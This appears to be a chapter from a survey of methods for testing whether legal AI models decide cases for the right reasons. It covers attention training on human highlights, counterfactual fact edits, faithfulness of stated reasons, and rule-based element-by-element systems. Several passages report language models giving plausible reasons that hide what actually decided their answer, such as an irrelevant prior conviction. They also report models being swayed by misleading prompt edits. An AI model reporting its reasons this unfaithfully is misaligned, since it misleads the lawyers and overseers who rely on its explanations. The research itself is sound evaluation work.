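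### Training a model on human highlights

If a model attends to the wrong words, a developer can try to correct it during training. In attention regularisation, the program minimises a combined error:

L = L_c + λL_r

L_c is the usual error in predicting the outcome. L_r measures how far the model's attention weights are from a target that gives more weight to the words people have highlighted, and λ sets how much L_r counts. The method assumes that a model which attends to the right words will also base its prediction on them.

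Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this assumption with a control that earlier studies lacked. They trained some models to attend to human highlights and others to attend to the same number of random words. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, random words often improved performance as much as human highlights did, probably because the extra requirement adds noise to training and keeps the model from memorising its examples. A better score after such training is therefore not evidence that the model has learned the human reasons.

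Kamp and colleagues also found mixed results. They trained four models on 14 versions of six non-legal tasks, and attention regularisation raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations. About ten of these gains were reliable by their own test of consistency, which used only three training runs each. The largest gain they describe was for BERT, which became 14% better at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data.

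Human highlights were more effective against the planted punctuation. The table gives F1-scores for BERT with one of the five ways of measuring L_r. In the reversed reviews, the punctuation points to the wrong answer.

| Training reviews with the shortcut | Attention target | Unaltered reviews | Reversed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 25% | Random words | 0.86 | 0.09 |
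| 25% | Human highlights | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 75% | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Human highlights | 0.83 | 0.01 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, BERT learned much more about the language of the reviews from human highlights, as its score on unaltered reviews shows. But its predictions still followed the punctuation almost every time the punctuation and the language conflicted. DeBERTa, a related model, did better with another version of L_r. Its score on the reversed reviews rose from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random words. The training can weaken a shortcut without removing it, and only the reversed reviews show how much of it is left.

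These experiments used mostly short texts, and the method may work less well on judgments. If a lawyer marks 485 words and the target divides attention equally among them, each word gets about 0.2%, which gives the model little guidance about any particular fact. The developer must also decide whose highlights to use. On hate speech, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results from words marked by at least one annotator than from words marked by all of them. Combining the two Strasbourg lawyers' highlights this way would give a target of about 700 words per case, spreading attention even more thinly than either lawyer's highlights alone.

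For known shortcuts, the approach of T.Y.S.S and colleagues takes less work because an expert sorts a list of suspicious words instead of marking thousands of judgments. The main advantage of training on highlights is that it can direct the model towards an element it is not using, which this approach cannot do.

Attention regularisation directly rewards a model during training for matching its attention to the lawyers' highlights, so a close match is no longer evidence that the model uses the lawyers' reasons. To test that, a checker would have to change the facts in the highlighted passages and see whether the prediction changes as the statute requires.

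## Language models that state their reasons, 2023 to 2026

A language model can write out reasons along with its answer. A checker can compare those reasons with the statute element by element, to see whether they cover ownership, value, intention and the defence, whether they state each one correctly, and whether the facts they cite are in the file. Highlights don't allow this, because a marked passage doesn't show how the model used it. But the model also generates the reasons, and they may not describe what produced the answer.

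### Complete reasons for an answer that follows a shortcut

Suppose a man with an old conviction for burglary takes a neighbour's drill, and the police find him at a pawnbroker's. A language model returns "theft" with these reasons:

> The drill belonged to the neighbour and was worth £120. The man offered it to a pawnbroker, which shows that he meant to deprive the neighbour of it permanently. Nothing suggests that he believed he had a right to it.

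This covers every element, and a lawyer would probably approve of it. The checker then deletes the old conviction from the file and changes nothing else. The model now returns "not theft":

> The drill belonged to the neighbour and was worth £120. But a person who pawns goods can redeem them, so the file does not show that the man meant to deprive the neighbour of the drill permanently.

These reasons are arguable too. The conviction decided the answer, although it is not an element of theft and neither text mentions it. The model could justify that answer under the intention element because courts infer intention from conduct, and the same conduct often supports two inferences. The value element would be harder to use this way, since writing that £120 is less than £50 would be an obvious mistake. Comparing the reasons with the statute therefore catches more errors on determinate elements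 than on open-textured ones.

A model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first, so that it computes the answer from a text that includes them. Even then, the model may have settled on the answer before writing the reasons. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which language models committed to an answer before writing the reasoning for it, or followed something in the prompt that the reasoning did not mention.

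*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) names two errors a model can make in reporting what it relied on. In an omission, the model leaves out information that influenced its answer, such as the conviction. In a false attribution, it lists information that had no influence, such as the pawnbroker if the conviction alone decided the case. The omission rate is the share of influential items that the model omits, and the false-attribution rate is the share of items without influence that it lists. The overall score is one minus the average of the two rates. A model that lists every fact in the file omits nothing but scores only 0.5, the same as a model that lists nothing. This matters in law because good drafting covers every element, whether or not it was in doubt.

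### What lawyers' ratings measure

Researchers usually assess stated reasons by asking lawyers to grade them. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,623 judgments of the Supreme Court of India in which legal experts had marked the facts that made one or more of seven criminal provisions apply. Four language models predicted the provisions and explained their predictions. Experts rated 49 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the predicted provision, or contradicting it) to 4 (directly and completely supporting it). The last column of the table gives the F1-score for the predictions, averaged over the seven provisions.

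| Model | Average rating | Rated 4 | Rated 0 | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.91 | 47 | 0 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 3.83 | 46 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 3.51 | 43 | 6 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.16 | 38 | 10 | 0.57 |

Only five of the 196 ratings fall between 0 and 4, so the averages mostly reflect how often an explanation failed completely. Llama's ten zeros include cases where it produced no explanation.

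The ratings are much higher than the F1-scores because the experts judged how well an explanation fitted the *predicted* provision. A wrong prediction with a matching explanation could therefore earn a 4. A correct prediction could also come with bad reasons. In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted the provision on rioting but relied on a scuffle at a hospital, which does not establish the offence. The experts had marked a different passage, in which the accused led a group that assaulted and threatened the staff.

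An explanation can receive a rating of 4 without covering every element of the offence. One explanation for murder that received a 4 describes a man striking another with a sword, but does not state that the blows killed anyone. Another rating looks like a mistake. For the offence of making evidence disappear, an expert gave a 4 to a sentence about extra compensation under a land acquisition law, and a 0 to a sentence about someone handing part of a severed head to the accused.

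Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, asked three practising advocates to grade explanations of Indian appeal judgments. Each advocate rated 25 explanations from each of four models, from 1 to 5, for clarity, usefulness to a lawyer, and "linking", or how well the explanation connects the facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome. The paper's accuracy figures come from two sets of appeals, one with 3,044 cases and one with 56.

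| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | Accuracy, larger set | Accuracy, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 71.7% | 76.8% |

Mistral was the least accurate model on both sets, yet its explanations ranked second on linking. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 on linking, so at most about three of its 75 ratings were below 5. If its 25 explanations were typical, about five argued for the wrong outcome, and nearly all the linking ratings for those five must also have been 5.

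The advocates agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's, was between 0.63 and 0.70), so the ratings measure something that lawyers can recognise. But the design rules out any conclusion about faithfulness. Nair and Anish's system first summarises the court's own ruling from the document, then predicts the outcome by comparing that ruling with what the appellant wanted. It then writes the explanation, with the predicted outcome as one of the inputs. The explanation therefore had no part in the prediction, and it can repeat the court's reasoning.

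A model's predictions can be close to guesses when it doesn't see the court's reasoning. In *NyayaRAG* by Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), Llama 3.1 8B predicted and explained Indian Supreme Court decisions. Given only the facts, it was right in 51% to 54% of cases, and adding the statutes and precedents that the judgment cited did not help. The model had to justify every prediction, including the nearly half that were wrong, and a scale that measures how well a justification fits the prediction could give those justifications full marks.

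High ratings do show that a lawyer can follow the reasons and thinks they support the answer. This plausibility is useful because a lawyer who can follow an argument can also find the flaw in it. A separate mark for each element would be more informative than one overall score for comparing the reasons with a statute. Graders could also record the type of mistake. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of explanations of Vietnamese law, uses nine types, including invented legal consequences, wrong explanations of a legal term, and simplification that loses an important nuance.

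### Changing one fact in the text

To find out whether an answer depends on an element, a checker can apply the element test to text. She changes the one fact that decides the case and runs the model again, then restores that fact, changes one that the statute makes irrelevant, and runs it once more. She compares both the answers and the stated reasons. In the reasons, she looks for a change in the model's finding on the element, since the wording will vary anyway.

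| Fact changed | Answer | Finding in the reasons | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Changes | Changes | The result the statute requires |
| Decisive | Stays | Changes | The answer does not depend on the finding |
| Decisive | Changes | Stays | The reasons do not account for the answer |
| Decisive | Stays | Stays | The model ignores the element |
| Irrelevant | Stays | Stays | The result the statute requires |
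| Irrelevant | Changes | Changes or stays | The model uses a shortcut |

In the last row, the reasons may mention the irrelevant fact, which makes the mismatch visible, or they may leave it out, as they did with the burglary conviction.

It is still hard to change one fact in a judgment and leave everything else alone. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to write an "innocent" version of a case in which the accused was guilty, with instructions that address several of the difficulties. The model must change only one element and keep the people, places and harm the same. It must replace any sentence that conflicts with the change. If the accused committed the act several times, the change must cover every occasion that would be enough for a conviction. The model must not use self-defence, mental disorder or any other doctrine to make the accused innocent, so a checker who wants to test an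 exception has to write separate pairs of cases for it. The checker should also read the pairs herself, since a language model may not follow its instructions.

A language model can change its answer even when the case file stays the same, so a checker needs to run the original file several times before attributing a changed answer to her edit. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured this for moral rather than legal verdicts, with four models and 2,939 everyday conflicts. When nothing in the text had changed, the models still gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range and therefore no evidence that the edits mattered. Retelling the story from another person's point of view changed 24.3%, well above the range.

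Two studies apply the method to Chinese criminal law. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) replaces legally irrelevant facts in real judicial documents and sends each version to the model separately, so the model cannot compare them. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) write that this line of work has found pervasive inconsistency and bias, with errors that affect some groups more than others.

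Chen and colleagues built 8,000 short cases and asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which provisions applied. They tested edits that should change the answer, such as making an intentional act negligent, moving an amount across a threshold or adding self-defence. They also tested edits that should not change it, though most of these were attempts to mislead the model, such as a fabricated authority, the wrong name for the charge or an instruction to reach a particular verdict.

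| Prompt | Output changed when it should | Output changed when it should not | Score for correct provisions after a decisive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74% | 94% | 0.69 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 96% | 0.71 |

The middle column is calculated from the paper's figure for unchanged outputs. Taken at face value, the model was more likely to change its answer when the law required it to stay the same than when the law required a change. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because a deliberate attempt to mislead is a stronger edit than a changed fact. The model also outputs a set of provisions, so adding one probably counts as a change. But the comparison shows why a checker needs both tests. Chen and colleagues count any change as a success in the first column, so a model that gave a different random answer every time would score 100%.

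Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step made almost no difference, and it did not help the model tell similar offences apart, such as theft and fraud. When a group of easily confused provisions was relevant, GPT-5.2 picked exactly the right ones in 59% of cases with the plain prompt and 56% with reasoning. These scores measure only the answers, not whether the written reasons changed with the facts, so they are not enough to distinguish a model that overlooked a fact from one that stated it correctly and then disregarded it.

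### Puzzles with exceptions to exceptions

Legal questions rarely have a single undisputed answer, so it is difficult to tell a reasoning error from a defensible reading. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating puzzles about witnesses. The rule is that we should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. Alice says that the train is late, and Bob says that Alice is lying, so we should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, we should believe Alice again. The puzzle has the same structure as a rule whose exception has its own exception.

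In a single chain, the answer is "yes" if the number of witnesses is odd and "no" if it is even. In a branching puzzle, several chains lead to Alice, and we should believe her only if every chain has an even number of witnesses. One unanswered accusation discredits her, just as one valid defence defeats a charge. The program can generate puzzles of any length, and it varies the names and statements so that a model cannot have memorised the answers.

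Steging and colleagues tested seven models in January 2025. The chains had up to 25 witnesses and the branching puzzles up to 15. The last two columns give Matthews correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model | Accuracy on chains | Branching, in order | Branching, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.4% | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 24.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% | 13.6 | 19.4 |
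| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.7 | 32.3 |
| o1-preview | 100% (75 puzzles) | Hard selection only | Not tested |

The correct answer to 91% of the branching puzzles is "no". Of the six models that attempted the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, scoring 86.8% with the statements in order and 89.7% with them shuffled. A program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than all six.

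Most of the errors were false "yes" answers. GPT-4o answered "yes" to 95% of the ordered branching puzzles in which Alice should be believed, but only 15% of its "yes" answers were correct. (The paper's tables for ordered puzzles swap the headings of these two figures, as the accuracy scores confirm.) o1-preview, which OpenAI presented as a reasoning model, was tested on 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It made 22 mistakes, all of them false "yes" answers. The equivalent error in a legal case is to convict someone because one defence failed, while overlooking another that succeeded.

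The models' written reasons suggested why they got some puzzles wrong. In a puzzle with two witnesses, GPT-4o mini rejected Bob's statement because nobody had corroborated it, a requirement the model had added to the rules. In another puzzle, Bob and Charlie both accused Alice, and Dan accused Charlie. GPT-4o worked down the list, mentioned Bob, and then based its conclusion on Dan alone. This response led Steging and colleagues to suspect that GPT-4o tended to accept whichever statement it read first, and they tested this by changing the order. When they put Dan first and Alice last, it got the puzzle right. Across all the branching puzzles, shuffling the statements made GPT-4o answer "yes" less often and improved its score, which supports their explanation.

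The models also gave different answers to puzzles with the same structure but different names and statements. Steging and colleagues call the models brittle, though they did not repeat identical prompts, so some of the variation may be random. All seven models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The generator remains useful because it can produce longer and more complex puzzles as models improve.

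### Interactions between phrases

A checker can also measure how the words of a case affect the verdict, without relying on the model's written reasons. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) does this by measuring interactions, the parts of an output that depend on particular combinations of inputs. The researchers tested two general models, Qwen2.5 14B and a DeepSeek R1 model of the same size, and two legal models, SaulLM 7B and BAI-Law 13B.

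For each case, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases. A group of 16 experts and volunteers then sorted them into three classes. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. The question is whether Andy committed assault:

| Class | Meaning | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A direct reason for the verdict | "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured" |
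| Irrelevant | Background that is not a direct reason | "morning", "had an argument" |
| Forbidden | Misleading, here because it concerns Bob | "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring", "death" |

The program masks the phrases in every possible combination, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the case, and records the model's score for the verdict each time. It then expresses the scores as a sum of "and" interactions, which count when all their phrases are present, and "or" interactions, which count when at least one is. An "and" interaction is reliable if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The program divides an "or" interaction equally among its phrases, and the relevant phrases' share is reliable. The final measure is:

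reliable share = total size of the reliable effects ÷ total size of all effects

The size of an interaction here ignores its sign. In the Andy and Bob case, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law, although both gave the right verdict. Across five datasets, with 100 cases for each task, the researchers report that more than half of the interactions were unreliable. The measure combines irrelevant and forbidden phrases, so it does not show how much each contributed to the unreliable share.

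Unreliable effects can cancel out, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. In SaulLM, "death" lowered the score for assault by 1.04, while "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "injuring" by 0.19. The sizes of these effects add up to 2.16, but together they changed the score by only 0.08. In the study, over 60% of the interaction effects cancelled out in this way. Deleting everything about Bob might therefore hardly affect the verdict on Andy. Relying on this is still risky, because the effects may not cancel out if Bob uses a brick instead of a shovel.

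In a second case, the effect did not cancel out. The file described two men with a knife robbing Andy, a judge, and SaulLM's verdict was robbery. The model gave the same verdict when the researchers described Andy as a lawyer or a policeman, but not when they described him as a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's job is irrelevant to robbery, so the model failed this changed-fact test. The result is more convincing evidence than the reliable share because it doesn't depend on a theory about how to divide up the score.

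The researchers also found that most of the influence came from single phrases or small groups of phrases, and they take this as a challenge to the belief that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. Their experiment cannot support that conclusion, because they measured the score for giving the verdict immediately after the case, without any written reasoning. The finding applies only to models that answer directly.

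### Whether the named law makes a difference

Sadhu and colleagues tested models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. They told each model to name the law it relied on, then changed the law in the question while keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether a state had violated Article 8 (private life) of the European Convention on Human Rights, then whether it had violated Article 3 (torture). If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, a model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

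The seven models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters and dated from 2024 and 2025. Six belonged to the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and the seventh was trained for legal reasoning. None was a leading commercial model. Each answered about 30 cases per comparison, and not every task included all seven models.

| Task | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
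| European human rights cases | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court cases | One area of law with another | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation with another | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing the holding of a precedent | The precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

The models named the right law in 67% to 100% of their answers, and Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming a law is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. The conclusion is sound, but the figures in the table don't measure the gap between naming a law and applying it, because the correct verdict is often the same under both laws. In the confidentiality agreements, the correct verdict differed in only 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time, and the models changed theirs slightly more often.

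The models changed their verdict in only 50% to 67% of the 12 cases where it should have changed. If all their answers were usable, they must also have changed it in five to nine of the other 18 cases, where it should have stayed the same. Their verdicts responded to the obligation in the question, but often in the wrong cases. Some of this may be noise, since rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the human rights cases.

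The low figures for precedents are the weakest evidence because, as Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, the excerpt around the precedent's name may contain enough information to identify the holding. A model that read the excerpt properly would then have no reason to change its choice.

They also tried to find out when each model reached its verdict. After every sentence of the reasoning, they used the model's internal numbers to estimate which verdict it was heading for. They counted the model as committed from the sentence after which this estimate stopped changing. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, no model committed before it had named the article. This is little reassurance, because the prompt required the name and the models usually gave it in the first sentence, which left hardly any earlier point to measure. From the point of commitment onwards, the models named the article again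 in only 20% to 70% of cases. A model can use an article without repeating its name, so this does not show that the rest of the reasoning did not depend on it.

Sadhu and colleagues summarise other research from 2026 that reached similar conclusions outside law. Li and colleagues followed nine models through their reasoning and found that the answer implied by the internal numbers matched the one in the text at only 61.9% of the steps. Somov and colleagues altered the intermediate results of 12 models, and the final predictions often did not change accordingly. Arcuschin and colleagues found that even frontier models sometimes rationalise an answer after the fact. In law, Jambula changed the facts of American tort cases and checked whether the models revised their accounts of which factors mattered. The models did so for moderately well-known factors but not for the most standard ones, which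 is what we would expect if a model recites the standard factors whatever the facts are.

A checker can test whether a model's explanation is faithful without access to the model's internal numbers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a second language model the original question and the first model's answer and explanation, and asks it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. For example, the first model might say that a woman who rode off on a £40 bicycle did not commit theft because she thought it was hers. The second model would then predict the same answer for a £100 bicycle. If the first model had actually relied on the bicycle being worth less than £50, it would answer "theft" for the £100 bicycle, and the wrong prediction would show that its explanation was unfaithful.

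The second model's instructions state that the first model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer every time will not work. A lawyer in the second model's place would need the same warning, because she knows what the statute requires and may predict that answer instead of the one the explanation implies the first model will give.

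## Models that decide element by element, 2022 to 2026

Element tests, attribution scores and edited judgments are ways to examine a finished classifier that goes straight from a case to an outcome. A developer can avoid some of this work by building the elements into the system, so that one component decides whether each element is met and explicit rules taken from the statute derive the outcome. For the theft provision, the first component would answer five yes-or-no questions about ownership, possession, value, intention and belief in a right. A one-line program would then combine the answers as `(O or P) and V and I and not R`.

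Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, describe three stages of reasoning after the facts are established. The first is to ascribe factors, which are legally significant patterns of fact. The second is to resolve the issues using those factors, and the third is to determine the outcome from the issues. Machine learning suits the first stage best, because nobody can list every way a case file might describe an unfair trial.

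### From a file to an outcome

In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) wrote rules for the later stages under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They built a hierarchy of conditions from the European Court's own guides, with help from an expert on the Court. Steging and colleagues generated their artificial cases from a version of this hierarchy. The printed version has 35 yes-or-no questions, 12 intermediate conditions and five issues: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the application is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of defence. If the answer on all five issues is yes, there is no violation.

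In an invented case, a man who speaks only Polish stands trial in Germany. According to the file, he received a detailed charge sheet in German, a lawyer defended him for free, and an interpreter attended the hearing. Everything else was in order.

| Stage | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Told of the charge in the right language: no. Told what the crime was: yes. Given the details: yes | The text of the file |
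| Intermediate condition | Informed promptly: no | Requires all three factors |
| Issue | Minimum rights of defence: no | Requires six conditions, including this one |
| Outcome | Violation | All five issues must hold for there to be no violation |

Readers can trace the explanation for the outcome by reading the table from the bottom up. The explanation is certainly faithful for the last three rows, because the program computed the outcome from exactly these findings.

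For some conditions, courts weigh factors for one side against factors for the other, which a model cannot express with "and" and "or" alone. In American trade secrets law, an owner's security measures count in his favour, and the ease of duplicating the information counts against him. Collenette and colleagues cite *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, where the court noted that courts had protected information even when competitors could easily duplicate it. A developer can encode this as a rule that ranks security measures above ease of duplication, but only as far as precedent settles the ranking.

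The researchers entered the factors of 39 Article 6 judgments by hand, and the program agreed with the Court in 38 of them. (They report 39 of 40 because one case appears twice.) They compare this result with the 84% that Aletras and colleagues reported for Article 6, but the two figures measure different things. A judgment states which right the state violated, so a person who reads it and marks the corresponding factor as missing has nearly supplied the outcome. The result shows that the rules usually reproduce the Court's decisions when the factors are entered correctly.

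### Faults in the encoded rules

Once the factors are fixed, nothing else, such as the applicant's address, can affect the outcome. Other evidence cannot outweigh a missing element, although it can in a model that adds up weighted words. The design guarantees only that the outcome follows the encoded rules, which may misstate the law.

Article 6 allows a court to exclude the public from a trial for certain reasons, such as protecting a child, but requires it to pronounce its judgment publicly. The rule that Collenette and colleagues print accepts only two situations. Either nothing calls for privacy and both the hearing and the judgment are public, or something does and neither is public. The rule therefore wrongly treats a court as violating Article 6 if it hears a child's case in private and then announces its judgment in public.

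Another printed rule combines two questions, whether the applicant waived the right to defend himself and whether he tried to escape trial. It has the form "(waived and did not escape) or did not escape", which reduces to "did not escape", so the answer about the waiver never affects the result. This is the same kind of mismatch as the missing age condition in Bench-Capon's networks, but he needed test cases to find that one, and this one can be found by simplifying the formula on paper. If the program follows the printed rules, the 40 test cases did not expose the fault in either rule.

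The wording of a question can also cause errors. The one case that came out wrong, *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, did so because of a single factor about delay. The printed question is "Did the government cause any unreasonable delays?", but the program treats "yes" as meaning that the government did *not* cause any. Someone who truthfully answered "yes" would have produced this error, though the paper does not say that this happened.

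Steging and colleagues' published formula classifies a case as a violation when all five issues hold. If the issues kept their meaning, this reverses the law. The reversal did not harm their experiment, because swapping the names of the two outcomes leaves every Matthews correlation unchanged. But a system that used the formula to decide real applications would find a violation whenever the trial was fair.

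A lawyer therefore has to review the rules as well as the factors. When Collenette and colleagues surveyed lawyers about a related program for admissibility, one asked for references to the most important cases. The researchers suggest linking each rule to the clause or case it came from, which would also let a reviewer check the rules one at a time.

### Finding factors in real judgments

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, tried to automate the step that Collenette and colleagues had done by hand. Their revised hierarchy has five issues, 18 intermediate conditions and 34 factors, and it treats the public hearing and the public judgment as separate conditions. The automation relied on labels from 27 final-year law students, who read the Court's legal reasoning in its judgments and recorded whether each intermediate condition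 was relevant and, if so, satisfied.

The students' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations. The two lawyers who highlighted words in Strasbourg cases reached only 0.24. The students had an easier task because they could read the Court's reasons, but naming a condition probably also leaves less room for disagreement than choosing words.

The researchers then trained 57 models, one for each issue, condition and factor, on 673 cases. Each was a version of BERT that read only the facts section of each judgment. The table gives averages for each level, with Matthews correlations multiplied by 100.

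| Level | Models | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Matthews correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 5 | 81.0% | 78.9% | 34 | 8 to 65 |
| Intermediate conditions | 18 | 88.2% | 89.0% | 30 | 0 to 66 |
| Factors | 34 | 88.2% | 90.0% | 32 | 0 to 70 |

Mumford and colleagues call the results very encouraging. The average correlations are well above 0, so the models learned something. But they are far from reliable enough to replace a person who enters the factors, and the weakest learned nothing useful. Performance was worst for conditions that few cases raise. Each element here has its own score, so the weak ones are easy to identify.

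The experiment also does not predict outcomes, so the paper reports no accuracy for them. The researchers merged "satisfied" and "not satisfied" into one label, so the models predict only whether a condition is relevant. Applying the rules requires knowing whether the applicant had an interpreter, which a model cannot establish by detecting a dispute about interpreters.

The scores for the 34 factors are the hardest to interpret. A pilot had shown that labelling individual factors was too demanding, so the researchers calculated the labels from those of the intermediate conditions. This gives all the factors under one condition the same probabilities. For example, "told of the accusation" and "told of the details" fall under one condition, so the scores cannot show whether the models distinguish between them.

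### Shortcuts inside a factor

A model that detects a factor can use a shortcut, just as a model that predicts an outcome can. In the 2016 study of Strasbourg judgments, names of months appeared in a topic that the researchers associated with delay. A detector for unreasonable delay might count dates, which would work until it was given a short case with many hearings. Similarly, if the detector for intention responds to the man's burglary conviction, the rules will receive "intended to keep the drill: yes" and correctly derive "theft" from it.

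In *Explaining Factor Ascription* (2021), Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argued that an explanation of an outcome must include how each factor was ascribed. In their later paper, they acknowledge that high scores do not show that the models ascribe factors for the right reasons. They plan to examine the attention weights, but the studies of highlights found that such weights are uncertain evidence.

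Changing the facts is a better test, and it is simpler here than for an ordinary classifier. To test how an ordinary classifier handles the defence to theft, a checker needs cases that meet every other element. When the system gives a separate answer for the defence, she can read that answer in any case, whether or not the other elements are met. She still has to rewrite the text convincingly and repeat the work for every factor.

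### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a benefit has five conditions, all of them required, and that the system finds each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five findings are correct in 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77% of cases. The effect on outcomes depends on the claimant:

| Claimant | Right outcome | Right outcome with all five findings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five conditions | 77% | 77% |
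| Fails exactly one | 96% | 77% |

The system refuses 23% of the people who qualify but pays only 4% of those who fail one condition. A single false "no" causes a refusal, whereas the system pays wrongly only if it misses the failed condition and gets the other four right. In the second row, 19% of claimants get the right outcome even though at least one finding is wrong.

A system that is 95% accurate on each of five conditions will get all five right in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on how its errors overlap. Real errors probably overlap, since a badly written file makes several conditions hard to find at once, and this raises the share of cases with no errors. If errors were independent, the system would need to be about 99% accurate on each condition to get all five right in 95% of cases. With independent errors and 95% accuracy on each of 35 questions, it would answer all of them correctly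 in only 17% of cases.

### Complete systems on generated cases

*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that predicts a case's outcome from its text. A language model wrote a description of each case in the two datasets used in the element tests, the invented welfare claims and the Dutch tort cases. Neural networks extract the facts from each description. A program called ABALearn then learns rules with exceptions from the extracted facts and known outcomes of 1,000 cases.

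Adapting the extractor to the tort cases raised its F1-score for facts by 22.8% and the F1-score for outcomes by 33%. The complete system did better than classifiers built on an unadapted BERT, but worse than classifiers fine-tuned on the same cases. On the welfare claims, it came within 5% of fine-tuned Legal-BERT. The learned rules did much better when given the true facts, so extraction caused most of the loss in performance.

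Because ABALearn induces its rules from data, as the programs of the early 2000s did, its design no longer guarantees that the final step follows the statute. One printed rule imposes a duty to pay if there was damage and a breach of a statutory duty that was not meant to prevent it, *unless* the act caused the damage. Vasileiadis and colleagues apply this rule to a case in which all four facts are true, and the result is "no duty to pay". This result is correct under the Dutch Civil Code because the statutory duty was not meant to prevent the damage. But the rule rejects the claim because the act caused the damage, even though the Code requires causation for liability.

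The example may be only an illustration, and the paper's sample of the data labels the same facts "duty to pay". Still, a lawyer would immediately notice the fault in that rule. Another learned exception combines eight facts and would give her more trouble, and the researchers concede that the reasoning can be difficult to follow.

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses precedents instead of a statute. A language model reads each past case and identifies the factors it shares with the new case. A fixed procedure then lets a more specific precedent override a less specific one. Suppose a bank refused a credit card to someone with a limited credit history, but approved one for someone who also had a low income and a long, stable job. A new applicant with a limited history and a good relationship with the bank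 is refused, because the second precedent depends on facts she lacks.

In a test on invented credit card applications, this system beat a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new case had many factors. The test also made extracting factors easier than it would be in practice, because Fungwacharakorn and colleagues removed the most ambiguous descriptions, keeping only those from which a language model could recover exactly the intended factors.

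### What the design costs

Students spent about 216 hours, not counting their training, labelling 695 Strasbourg judgments under one article, and the labels still did not cover the lowest level of the hierarchy. Collenette and colleagues point out that conventional classifiers also depend on human work, since someone has to write the statement of facts used as input. In their view, answering the program's questions takes no more effort than writing that statement. This is plausible for a judge's staff, who know the file, but less so for an agency with thousands of applications already written in ordinary prose.

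Such programs also need maintenance, although the hierarchy keeps the work small. Each condition depends only on those directly below it, so a developer can change one without affecting unrelated rules. The admissibility program, published in 2023, still checks whether the application arrived within six months of the final domestic decision, although the limit had been four months since February 2022. A developer can correct this by editing a few lines, whereas a classifier trained on older cases would need new examples, few of which would exist at first.

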